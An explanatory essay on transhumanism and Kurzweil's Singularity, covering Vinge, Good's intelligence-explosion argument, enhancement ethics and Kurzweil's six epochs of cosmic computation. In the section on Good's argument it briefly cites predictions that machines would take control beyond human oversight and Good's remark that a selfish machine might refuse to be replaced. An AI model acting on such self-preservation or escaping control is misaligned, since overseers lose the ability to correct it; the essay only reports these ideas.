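# Kurzweil's post-human vision and the influence of transhumanism on thinking about advanced AI

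## What do "transhuman", "posthuman" and "Singularity" mean?

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. A transhuman is a person partway through that change, still plainly human but altered beyond the ordinary range by drugs, implants or changed genes. The futurist FM-2030, who helped popularize the term in the 1980s, explained it as short for "transitional human". A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose capacities far exceed what unaided human biology allows. Someone who had lived 500 years in good health would qualify, and so would a vastly capable mind running on a computer. Nobody has fixed the boundary between transhuman and posthuman, and its exact position matters little. It matters more that "posthuman" covers both altered people and machines that people build,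 because someone may welcome one and fear the other.

Ray Kurzweil, born in New York in 1948, is the best-known forecaster of a posthuman future. He made his name as an inventor. His company released a machine in 1976 that scanned printed pages and read them aloud to blind users, and a synthesiser in 1984 that imitated a grand piano unusually well. His books on the future of intelligence are *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), *How to Create a Mind* (2012) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He has worked at Google since 2012, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives his title there as "AI Visionary".

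The Singularity is Kurzweil's name for a period around 2045 when merging with machines multiplies human intelligence beyond present understanding. His fullest short account is the Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. He expects technology in that period to change so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life, including death. He also expects the outcome to count as human: "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological." Much of this claim depends on how he defines "human". Kurzweil takes the mark of humanity to be the urge to reach past current limits, a definition so broad that it is hard to see what change would make his posthumans no longer human.

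Academic posthumanism is distinct from transhumanism, although they share vocabulary. Donna Haraway's *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985) and N. Katherine Hayles's *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) use cyborgs and information theory to question the old picture of a self-contained, rational human subject. Hayles objects in particular to treating the mind as information that could leave its body behind, as many transhumanists hope it will.

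### The idea before computers

The hope of remaking the human species is older than the machines now associated with it. In February 1923 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper called *Daedalus* to a Cambridge society. It includes an imaginary student essay from 150 years later, in which the first child grown outside the womb is born in 1951 and fewer than 30% of British children are eventually born of women. Haldane also thought that people first see each new interference with biology as a perversion and later accept it as a custom.

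The crystallographer J. D. Bernal went much further in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). He imagined people who, after an ordinary youth, give up the body and live on as brains in mechanical housings, with artificial senses and limbs. These brains could be wired together to form compound minds that outlast any single member. Bernal also saw that not everyone would want this, and suggested that the unaltered might end up living on Earth as if in a well-run zoo, without knowing it. Apart from computers, the book already covers most of what later transhumanists argue about.

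Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first director of UNESCO, brought the word "transhumanism" into general use. In his five-page essay *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015), he argues that most people live far below their capacity. His remedies are education, better towns, a policy to slow population growth, and training in what he calls spiritual development. He summarizes his idea as "man remaining man, but transcending himself." The essay contains little technology compared with Kurzweil's work, and no implants or thinking machines.

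The setting did carry over. Huxley opens with a universe that is becoming conscious of itself through human beings, and he makes humanity the unwilling "managing director" of evolution. Kurzweil's account of cosmic history ends in a stage titled "The Universe Wakes Up". Huxley was also a committed eugenicist from his student days, and one of his essay's premises is that society must aim at "quality of people, not mere quantity", though the policy he draws from it concerns population numbers. An organised transhumanist movement, with technology at its centre, formed only around 1990.

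### A borrowed word

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity has no finite value. The standard example is 1/*x*, which grows without bound as *x* shrinks towards zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where density in theory becomes infinite.

The use of "singularity" for an event in history goes back, at second hand, to the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about how accelerating technology and changing ways of life seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" in history, after which people could no longer live in the ways familiar to them. Ulam's sentence is the only record of the conversation, and it does not mention intelligent machines. Kurzweil quotes it as von Neumann's own statement, but the wording is Ulam's, and no one can now tell how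 much of it von Neumann said.

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls his January 1983 column in the magazine *Omni* his "first in-print fling" at the subject. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reprints the key passage, in which Vinge predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history will then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The same entry quotes Vinge saying in 2001 that von Neumann's earlier idea was "not quite the same thing", because for Vinge the cause is that technology produces something smarter than a human being.

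Ten years after the column, at a symposium that NASA sponsored, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the idea its standard form. He named four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large networks that wake up, together with their users
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman
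- biological improvement of the human brain

He said he would be surprised if the Singularity happened before 2005 or after 2030, but he also described how it might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the hardware of 1992 could have been as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Progress in hardware would then level off, and the Singularity would not occur.

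Kurzweil took up the word "Singularity" but was more optimistic than Vinge about what it would bring. In the abstract of his paper, Vinge announces the end of the human era and asks whether people can survive it. Kurzweil makes the third of Vinge's routes, the close link between person and machine, the main one, and he expects machines to treat unenhanced people with something like reverence.

### Three meanings

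By this point, "Singularity" referred to several claims at once. Fisher and Severini report nine overlapping theories, citing the researcher Anders Sandberg for the count, and single out the intelligence explosion, the merger and the event horizon as the most consequential. Merger, though, is more a way of reaching the Singularity than a separate thesis about history. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a more useful division in 2007 between accelerating change, a horizon for prediction, and an intelligence explosion.

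Accelerating change is the claim that technology improves at a steadily rising rate, and that the rise follows a curve regular enough to extrapolate. Kurzweil illustrates it with a lake where lily pads double every few days. The owner sees no danger when they cover less than 1% of the water and goes on holiday, but seven more doublings multiply the cover by 128 and fill the lake. Much earlier, in 1904, the historian Henry Adams generalized from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration". Fisher and Severini recount his later prediction that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which did not happen.

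A quantity that doubles every *d* years, *x*(*t*) = *x*₀ · 2^(*t*/*d*), is finite at every date. A true mathematical singularity needs faster growth. If a quantity's growth rate is proportional to its square, d*x*/d*t* = *kx*², the solution is *x* = 1/(*k*(*T* − *t*)), which goes to infinity at a definite date *T*. Kurzweil's law gives exponential growth, or at most exponential growth whose rate also rises exponentially, and neither becomes infinite at a finite date. In the Kurzweil Library chapter, he writes that there is no discontinuity, only growth so steep that it looks like a rupture to people with unenhanced brains. So he uses "Singularity" as a metaphor, and the year he attaches to it depends on how much change he decides is enough.

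The Singularity as a horizon means that people living before it cannot know what happens after it. Vinge, himself a science-fiction writer, said that writers in the genre who tried to extrapolate honestly were running into "an opaque wall across the future". In 1983 he remarked that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, which Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions, he said the Singularity is so named because things are "completely unknowable" past that point.

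The idea that the Singularity is a horizon we can't see past fits badly with accelerating change. If someone can extend a curve through the middle of the century and describe what comes after, the future isn't opaque to them. Kurzweil tries to keep both ideas. He says it is difficult "although not impossible" to look past the horizon, and then describes what lies beyond it in some detail. Vinge was stricter about the limits of prediction, but he also speculated, mostly through analogies with how humans treat animals.

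An intelligence explosion is a proposed mechanism by which machines able to design better machines would improve in a runaway cycle. This claim does not depend on the other two. The explosion could follow the first machine good enough to start it, even after a century of technological stagnation. Likewise, Adams's coal curve could have kept rising without anyone building an intelligent machine. The intelligence explosion is also the only one of the three claims supported by a proper argument.

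### Good's argument

The argument belongs to I. J. Good, a British statistician. He was not quite the first to see the danger. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 expecting thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and eventually to take control, and traces Good's own idea back to 1959. The version everyone cites is from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most writers date to 1965. It takes up one short paragraph, and its steps are these:

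1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to explain how they can control it.

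Whether anyone will build the first machine is a separate question, and Good thought it more probable than not within the twentieth century.

Step 3 holds up fairly well. If people managed to build the first such machine, and it is far better at design than they are, it should be able to design a better machine than they did. Step 4 needs an assumption that Good doesn't supply. For an explosion, the gains from one machine to the next must not shrink too quickly, and nothing in the definition of an ultraintelligent machine guarantees that. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third 5% better than the second, and the fourth 2.5% better than the third, with the gain halving each time. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but the series levels off about 21% above the first machine.

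A machine that could build a better successor would not necessarily do so. Good had pointed out a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a superior one. His answer was to let the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Kurzweil leaves out the proviso about control in step 5. He opens a section of his 2005 chapter with Good's paragraph but ends the quotation at "need ever make", with a full stop where the proviso should begin. Vinge quotes the proviso in full but doubts that it could hold, because such a machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

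None of the five steps involves a human being who has changed in any way. People appear only as the builders of the first machine and as the standard it exceeds, and ordinary people are enough for both roles. Good did consider improving people in his 1962 essay, but gave it a minor part. His main route starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers then work up, at many times the cost, to the equivalent of a human baby, and with a little more money to a baby Newton, which they educate and then ask to design its own successor. He guessed that this would happen in 1978. The hope of explosive progress would rest on "specially bred men and women" only if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling. He thought this unlikely, though he allowed that there might be a ceiling until such people worked on the problem.

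So a person can accept Good's argument and reject transhumanism, and Huxley's transhumanism doesn't depend on that argument. Vinge connected the two by treating amplified human minds and artificial ones as rival routes to the Singularity. He thought amplifying human minds was probably easier than building artificial ones, and had hoped it would clearly be safer too, but by the end of the paper he had given up that hope. He wrote that humans carry the legacy of millions of years of deadly competition, and that a mind built from scratch might be gentler.

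## What do transhumanists want, and are their arguments sound?

Good's argument gives no reason to want human beings to change, so transhumanists have had to argue for that separately. Max More, a British philosopher who moved to California, did much of the early work. In 1990 he published an essay that defined transhumanism in its modern sense, along with a first set of principles for a movement he called extropianism. "Extropy", a metaphorical opposite of entropy, means roughly a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. More co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1992, and many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on its mailing list in the mid-1990s.

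### The founding texts

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) sets out five principles: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The first calls for greater intelligence, an unlimited lifespan and the removal of political, cultural, biological and psychological limits on what a person can become. Dynamic optimism is mainly a rule of conduct rather than a forecast, and More contrasts it with faith, in which people wait passively for God, the state or extraterrestrials to solve their problems. Spontaneous order emerges when people coordinate without a central planner. This principle made free markets part of the doctrine, and transhumanists later divided over it.

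The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 to bring together transhumanists of all political views. Bostrom's *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (1998), a draft platform circulated that March, claimed a "moral right" to extend one's mental and physical capacities and argued that people would do better to embrace new technology than to ban it. The draft led to the movement's manifesto, *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998), which various people have since revised. The association, now called Humanity+, adopted an eight-point version in March 2009 that replaces the moral right with a milder preference for "wide personal choice" and omits the passage against bans.

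The 2009 version gives more space to danger than the draft, which named needless prohibition and the extinction of intelligent life as tragedies. It makes reducing existential risks (risks of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential) an urgent priority that deserves heavy funding. It also extends moral concern to all sentient beings, including animals and any artificial minds people may create.

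These documents mostly assert. For an argument one has to go to Bostrom (2003), in *Transhumanist Values*, who takes the core value to be the opportunity to explore the posthuman realm. His reasoning goes like this:

1. Human biology gives people access to only a small part of the possible ways of thinking, feeling and living.
2. Some of the ways it shuts out may be extremely valuable.
3. People can't settle the matter by imagining it, just as a chimpanzee can't work out what human life has to offer.
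4. So people have reason to develop the means of going there and finding out.

The third step also gives a reason for caution. If nobody can judge posthuman lives from our present position, nobody can rule out that many of them are dreadful, so the argument supports exploring only for as long as people can turn back. Bostrom partly accepts this. He wants the exploration to be careful and incremental, and he sets three conditions for it: global security, technological progress and wide access. He treats the first, which above all means avoiding existential catastrophe, as non-negotiable.

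A reader might also suspect that the argument requires people to give up their own values for alien ones. Bostrom answers with the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it, given perfect acquaintance with it and the clearest possible thinking. Posthuman goods could then already be among our values, though we don't yet recognise them. The answer is consistent, but unenhanced people can't check it because they lack the perfect acquaintance that Lewis requires.

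### Possible, permitted, good

In *Transhumanist Declaration*, a message to fellow transhumanists, Bostrom (1998) recalled his usual one-line definition of transhumanism, that people "can and should" overcome their biological limits. "Can" and "should" are separate claims, and they are usually accompanied by a third, that the law should let people do it.

Transhumanism makes the factual claim that enhancement is possible, but it needs only a loose version of that claim. More's *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* holds that no specific prediction is essential to the view. All of Kurzweil's predicted dates could be wrong without affecting the ethical arguments. The main opponents, whom transhumanists call bioconservatives, generally don't deny that enhancement is coming. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) describes them as more worried that the technology might succeed than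 that it might fail.

That leaves the claims about permission and value, and either can be true without the other. Many people think most cosmetic surgery is a mistake but would never vote to outlaw it. Conversely, a sport might have good reason to forbid a drug that would benefit each athlete who took it. Some writers go further and argue for a duty. The philosopher Julian Savulescu holds that parents choosing among possible children should pick the one likely to have the best life, though he thinks others may only persuade them, not coerce them.

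### Morphological freedom

Morphological freedom is the right to alter one's own body or leave it alone. More used the term in 1993, and Anders Sandberg made the best-known case for it in a 2001 talk in Berlin. The Center for Genetics and Society, a critic of the idea, quotes him as saying in the talk that this freedom is essential "to any future democratic society" as well as to transhumanism. The argument starts from self-ownership. If my body is mine, other people need a strong reason to stop me from changing it, and their disgust isn't strong enough. Bostrom accepts that society may have to restrict choices that substantially affect others, but he doesn't count moral affront as such an effect.

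For competent adults acting on themselves, this seems to me*—*or to anyone who already accepts a right to refuse treatment*—*

a hard argument to resist. Its strength comes from how little it covers. The Declaration places "reproductive choice technologies" under the same heading of personal choice, yet there a parent does the choosing and a child lives with the result. Ownership of one's own body gives a parent no title to the child's, and if anything it supports the child's claim against the parent. The right to leave one's body alone could also become thin in practice, if employers came to expect enhanced staff.

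### From medicine and schooling to enhancement

Transhumanists argue most often from continuity with things people already accept:

1. People already raise their abilities above what nature gave them. Vaccines strengthen the immune system, and schooling transforms what a mind can do.
2. Nearly everyone approves of this.
3. Biomedical enhancement pursues the same ends by other means.
4. A difference of means matters morally only if the new means bring harms of their own.
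5. So people who approve of vaccines and schools should approve of safe enhancement too.

The argument depends mostly on step 4. Peter Singer defends a similar principle for parents. He argues that if inflicting a condition on a newborn would be child abuse, then, other things being equal, parents may at least take steps to prevent their child from having it. But that principle is about preventing bad conditions, and it gives little support for raising a healthy child above the normal range. Critics can also point out that schooling is different because it involves the pupil's own effort and the pupil has a chance to resist. The argument gets weaker still as the proposed change gets larger, since no school has ever taken anyone beyond the human range, so it makes a decent case for improving memory but a much weaker one for becoming posthuman.

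### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) try to show that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the existing one. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some with a reliable supply and some with a much less reliable one. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable power, 60.2% preferred their current service and 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable power, 58.3% preferred their current service and 5.8% chose the more reliable one.

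To see how the test works, suppose that a safe and affordable treatment would raise everyone's score on today's intelligence tests by three points.

1. A critic judges that the consequences would be bad on balance. Perhaps people would grow bored more easily, or invent worse weapons.
2. Bostrom and Ord then ask about the opposite change. Would it be good if everyone lost three points, say from a little lead in the water?
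3. The critic almost certainly answers no.
4. The critic is now committed to the view that present average intelligence is a local optimum, better than the levels just above and just below it.
5. That would be a striking coincidence, so the critic owes an explanation. Without one, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

Let *G*(*λ*) be the overall goodness of the consequences when average intelligence is *λ*. If the curve is smooth, a small rise *δ* changes *G* by about *G*′(*λ*)·*δ*, and an equal fall changes it by about the same amount with the opposite sign. One of the two changes must therefore be an improvement, unless the slope *G*′(*λ*) happens to be close to zero, which is the coincidence in step 5.

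Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations a critic might offer. One is that evolution may have already set the trait at its best value, as it probably did for the ratio of heart size to body size. But the problems that once limited intelligence, such as feeding a large brain or giving birth to a baby with a large head, matter much less now that food is plentiful and caesarean sections are available, and evolution never selected for happiness. Another is that the disruption of changing may outweigh the gains, which is a fair reason for the United States to keep its old units of measurement. Raising intelligence, though, would bring lasting benefits in return for a one-time disruption.

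The critic may also appeal to risk. Bostrom and Ord reply that unknown consequences include unknown benefits, and that smarter people might handle pandemics and other dangers better. The last explanation is that morality concerns benefits to people who exist anyway, and doesn't require anyone to create better-off people. Even on that view, existing people have a reason to gain a little intelligence if they have a reason not to lose any.

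A second version, the double reversal test, handles these complications together. In this scenario, a chemical that will cause mild brain damage accidentally gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate, and it seems obvious that people should use it. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before the accident. Bostrom and Ord conclude that if people should not poison the water again to prevent this increase, there is a strong case that the therapy would have been worth using even without the accident.

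I find no comparable argument on the critics' side for the

 small, safe and universal improvement that the example describes. The test reaches less far than its popularity suggests, however. It concerns consequences only, and Bostrom and Ord leave open whether some enhancements might be wrong for other reasons. They also concede that it gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. They imagine a long series of poisonings and recoveries that leaves people far more intelligent than today, and challenge the critic to name the point at which to stop. The right place to stop would be the peak of the curve, if it has one, and nobody knows where that is.

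The test also doesn't favour every enhancement. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller would probably bring no net benefit, since clothes, buildings and vehicles fit people as they are. Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that critics can also meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they believed.

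### Human nature and dignity

Leon Kass, who chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, fears that mastery over human nature will strip things like sex, work and the life cycle of meaning. He grants that revulsion is not an argument, but he thinks that in some crucial cases it expresses wisdom people can't fully put into words. Haldane pointed out that practices first seen as perversions later become customs. This is awkward for Kass, because the revulsion may be a reaction to novelty. Kass could answer that people became less sensitive, and the history alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

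His council also came close to applying the reversal test to its own view. In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the council worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, but added that it would not wish for shorter ones. Bostrom and Ord point out that it never explained why the current maximum lifespan should be the right one.

Francis Fukuyama, the political theorist who called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea, argues that liberal democracy depends on something all humans share, which grounds their equal dignity and rights. He calls it Factor X but doesn't define it, and he worries that enhancement might destroy it. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi go further and predict that posthumans would see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, or that ordinary people would attack them first. They want the law to treat inheritable genetic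 modification as a crime against humanity.

Bostrom replies in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that posthumans could have dignity too, and that denying this is a double standard. Max More likewise bases moral status on a being's qualities, such as sentience and personhood, and gives similar status to beings with similar levels of them. This answers the charge that posthumans would fall outside morality, but it does less to protect the status of humans. If status rises with the level of a capacity, a being far above us might claim to count for more, which is what Fukuyama fears. More's position is safer if personhood works as a threshold, so that everyone past it counts equally. Against the prediction of violence, Bostrom's *History* denies that better health, memory or longevity would be likely to lead to slaughter. That is plausible for modest changes, but it offers limited reassurance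 about large ones, since people have enslaved one another over much smaller differences.

### Children whom others design

The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to enhancement because it expresses a drive for mastery and erodes our sense that children are gifts. He wants parents to stay "open to the unbidden", accepting qualities in their children that they didn't choose. Bostrom and Ord admit that his view may pass the reversal test, since he seems to think that parents already exert too much influence and should exert less. So the charge of status quo bias doesn't apply to him, and transhumanists have to dispute the value he places on this openness. They can ask why gratitude for a child should rule out improving the child's prospects when it doesn't rule out vaccination. Sandel can reply that vaccination protects health and doesn't attempt to design a person. His objection also has little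 bearing on adults who change only themselves.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that a person whose parents selected her genes may be unable to see herself as the author of her own life or as the equal of those who designed her. As an adult, she can contest her upbringing but not her genome. Bostrom and Ord respond that parents already shape their children through the choice of a partner, the timing of pregnancy, nutrition and child-rearing, and they ask whether less influence would be better. This weakens objections to the amount of control parents have, but Habermas is mainly concerned with the kind of control, a one-sided design decision that the child can't revise. The effects of an unhealthy diet in pregnancy are just as irreversible, but the parents didn't design them. His case is strongest against parents who select for a particular career or talent, and weaker against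 general improvements, such as a better memory, that would be useful in almost any life the child chose.

### Unequal access

Some critics doubt that enhancement would benefit anyone if everyone had it. The bioethicist Søren Holm asks what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there. This objection holds for positional goods, which help their owners only because others lack them. Bostrom agrees that extra height is one. Intelligence is only partly positional, because it can also lead to cures for diseases, which help people however clever their neighbours are.

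The harder problem is that the rich might get enhancements first. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the world would be better if the wealthy suffered slight brain damage, and whether it would have been better for nobody to read when only elites could. Few people would say yes to either. The test is less effective here than it looks, because a critic can reject brain damage on the ground that injuring people is wrong, whatever its effect on equality. Bostrom and Ord also note that for people of average welfare, any change, up or down, makes society less equal, so equality is at a local optimum there. *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, a thesis from Victoria University of Wellington, accepts that higher intelligence could benefit the individual but opposes enhancement because unequal distribution would probably do a serious injustice to those who couldn't pay.

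Bostrom's condition that access be wide is a reason to move quickly. He wrote in 2003 that about 150,000 people die every day without the chance to become posthuman, so faster progress means that fewer miss out. But speed and wide access can conflict, since new treatments often reach wealthy buyers first. Bostrom and Ord suggest, more practically, letting an enhancement onto the market and also offering it affordably through public health care.

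### Eugenics

Critics can easily hold Julian Huxley's eugenics against transhumanism. Bostrom argues that the record of the eugenics movement and of Soviet attempts to create better people is instead a reason to distrust central planning and leave the choice to individuals. His *History* adds that transhumanists and their critics both condemn the coercive and racist state programmes of the twentieth century.

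Removing the state from eugenics removes its worst abuses, including forced sterilisation. It doesn't remove the judgement that some human traits are better than others, which Savulescu's duty to select the best child makes explicit. In his own example, two embryos are identical except that one has a gene predisposing it to asthma, and most people would choose the other. Disagreement grows when the trait is deafness or short stature, where some of the disadvantage comes from how society treats people who have it. Individual choice protects against state coercion, but it is a weak safeguard against conformity, because thousands of parents responding to the same prejudice could produce a result that a eugenic planner would have wanted.

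### Who judges safety, and who pays

Libertarian and democratic transhumanists agree that adults should control their own bodies, but they disagree about government. In 1996 More promised to resist anyone who used the state to impose judgements about the safety and effectiveness of self-experimentation. He also described societies as evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system coordinated by markets. *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998) replaced the principle of spontaneous order with "open society", which favours the rule of law and is compatible with many kinds of institution, though not with theocracy or dictatorship.

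James Hughes, a sociologist who became secretary of the World Transhumanist Association, set out the alternative in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Under his "democratic transhumanism", government would regulate new technologies for safety and make the benefits available to everyone. For example, the 1996 principles would let adults buy a memory drug with uncertain side effects and bear the risk themselves. Hughes would want a public agency to test the drug first, and would then want poorer people to be able to get it.

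Max More reports that libertarians were probably the majority of transhumanists through the 1990s, and that liberal democrats, some of whom call themselves technoprogressives, later became just as prominent. This split affects how well the movement can answer the objection that access will be unequal. The most direct reply is public provision, but transhumanists who hold to the principles of 1996 can't easily use it. They are left hoping that competition will lower prices, as it has for many consumer goods, before the first buyers' advantages become entrenched.

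## What kind of civilisation does Kurzweil expect?

Most arguments for transhumanism leave open what a posthuman society would be like. Kurzweil describes one in some detail, as the continuation of a history that began with the first atoms. In the 2005 chapter that the Kurzweil Library reproduces, he divides this history into six epochs. Each epoch stores information in its own way and uses the methods of the previous one to produce something that handles information better. Kurzweil calls this use of earlier methods "indirection".

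In the first epoch, physics and chemistry, the structure of atoms and molecules holds the information. Carbon matters most, because a carbon atom can bond in four directions and so form large, intricate molecules. Some of these eventually began to copy themselves, which started the second epoch, biology. In this epoch DNA stores the information, as a growing record of evolutionary experiments. DNA then gave rise to animals with nervous systems, and in the third epoch patterns of neurons hold what an animal learns during its life. One species developed brains that could model the world abstractly, and thumbs that let it act on those models. That led to the fourth epoch, technology, in which hardware and software designs store the information.

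Kurzweil thinks each step goes faster because it builds on the results of the previous one. In a talk, *The Intelligent Universe* (Kurzweil, 2002), he gives the example of the Cambrian explosion, which established the basic body plans of animals in a few tens of millions of years and so allowed later evolution to centre on brains.

The first four epochs follow accepted science, but Kurzweil chose one line of descent because it leads to people and computers. Most living things never developed a brain, and bacteria have flourished without one for billions of years. The sequence shows that matter can give rise to technology, but is much weaker evidence that matter tends to do so or that two more epochs must follow.

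### The fifth epoch: merger

Kurzweil places the present late in the fourth epoch. In a statement for the website Big Think, he names two requirements for the fifth: machine intelligence equal to ours, and nanotechnology that can put it inside our bodies and brains. The main tool is the nanobot, a robot about the size of a blood cell that engineers would design molecule by molecule. Some nanobots would repair the body and reverse ageing. Billions of others would sit in the brain's capillaries and exchange signals with neurons, if this is feasible.

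Kurzweil expects biological intelligence to stay roughly the same size while the artificial part at least doubles every year. If the artificial part begins at a thousandth of the biological part, it catches up after ten doublings and is a billion times larger after thirty more. So "merger" describes the beginning of the process better than the end. In his 2002 talk, Kurzweil supposed that perhaps one part in a trillion of future intelligence would be biological.

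In the daily life Kurzweil describes, nanobots could replace the signals from your senses, so much of life would take place in virtual worlds, where your partner might choose a different body for you than you would choose yourself. Minds could join and separate again, which Kurzweil compares to falling in love, though he calls the biological version "fleeting and unreliable". In *The Singularity Is Near*, he expects cities and office buildings to become obsolete, because people will be able to meet anywhere in virtual reality and small local factories will make most goods.

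Physical surroundings would become adjustable too. Nanobots called foglets would link together to form any object, and would also control light and sound. A room full of them could contain a dining table at noon and a piano in the evening. Other nanobots would clean up pollution left by earlier industry. Kurzweil warns that the Singularity will also amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations.

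### The sixth epoch: matter that computes

In the sixth epoch, "The Universe Wakes Up", intelligence spreads into the matter around it. Kurzweil calls this saturation, meaning the use of matter and energy for computation as fully as physics allows. He measures progress towards it in calculations per second (cps).

| System | Kurzweil's figure (cps) |
|---|---|
| One human brain, reproducing what it does | 10¹⁶ |
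| One human brain, simulating the detail inside its neurons | 10¹⁹ |
| All human brains (10 billion at 10¹⁶) | 10²⁶ |
| An ideal one-kilogram computer that gives off little heat | 10⁴² |
| The same kilogram at the limit of physics | about 10⁵⁰ |
| Civilisation in 2099 | 10⁶⁰ |
| The whole universe | 10⁹⁰ |

An ideal one-kilogram computer, at 10⁴² cps, would have 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) times the capacity of all human brains together, at 10²⁶ cps. Using the higher estimate for a brain lowers the ratio to 10¹³, but the conclusion is much the same. The figure for 2099 is less settled, because elsewhere in the same book Kurzweil predicts that a thousand dollars will buy 10⁶⁰ cps in 2100, which would put a trillion dollars' worth at 10⁶⁹ cps.

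The physicist Seth Lloyd derives the limit for a kilogram in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*. He starts from the quantum-mechanical result that a system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where *ħ* is Planck's reduced constant. A computer can therefore perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations per second. A kilogram of matter contains *E* = *mc*², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To reach this limit, the machine would have to use all of its mass as energy. Kurzweil concedes that this happens in a thermonuclear explosion, and that keeping it inside a litre would take "careful packaging". Lloyd warns that designers may never reach these limits, however ingenious they become.

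The lower figure of 10⁴² is also generous. For a more realistic computer that keeps its bits in atomic nuclei, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* gives a ceiling of 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ operations per second. The designs Kurzweil cites come lower still. Anders Sandberg's "Zeus", a sphere of diamond-like carbon nearly twice as heavy as the Earth, would reach 10⁶¹ cps with 10²⁵ kilograms, or 10³⁶ per kilogram. Sandberg's "Uranos", a set of nested shells around the Sun, would reach only 10²⁷ per kilogram, fifteen powers of ten short of the ideal. Even so, one kilogram of Uranos would have ten times the capacity Kurzweil gives for all living human brains. It is therefore fairly safe to claim, as he does, that matter could compute far more than people do, but not that civilisation will come close to the physical limit.

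A high rate of computation is also a poor measure of intelligence. Kurzweil estimates that the particles in an ordinary one-kilogram stone already perform the equivalent of 10⁴² calculations per second, nearly all of them useless. He accepts that a machine also needs the right software, which he hopes to get by studying the brain.

Kurzweil expects civilisation to reach the limits of the solar system early in the twenty-second century. He says it would need only a twentieth of one percent of the system's matter to reach 10⁶⁹ calculations per second. But nearly all of that matter is in the Sun. A twentieth of one percent is 10²⁷ kilograms, about six times the mass of everything outside the Sun other than hydrogen and helium, so using even this share would require taking gas from Jupiter or the Sun.

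After that, intelligence has to expand outward. Kurzweil imagines this being done by swarms of nanobots travelling at close to the speed of light, not by crews in spaceships. A few nanobots would land in another planetary system, copy themselves using local carbon and other elements, and receive further instructions by transmission. In the end civilisation would "engineer the universe it wants". Nothing in this breaks the laws of physics, and Kurzweil's modest example is that people will use those laws to deflect a future asteroid on course for Earth.

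Kurzweil credits the last figure in the table, 10⁹⁰, to Lloyd, but *Computational capacity of the universe* gives it as the number of bits that the universe's matter can store, and Kurzweil also called it a number of bits in 2002. Lloyd's limit on operations is 10¹²⁰ over the whole history of the universe, or more than 10¹⁰² per second, so Kurzweil's figure is too low as a ceiling. The great distances between the matter are a harder problem for him.

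### Why he calls it human

Kurzweil's view that people enhanced by technology remain human rests partly on his broad definition of humanity as the species that reaches past its limits. He also argues from small steps. A person with one neural implant is still human, and so is a person with two. If ten nanobots in the brain make no difference, he sees no reason to draw a line at 500 million or 650 million.

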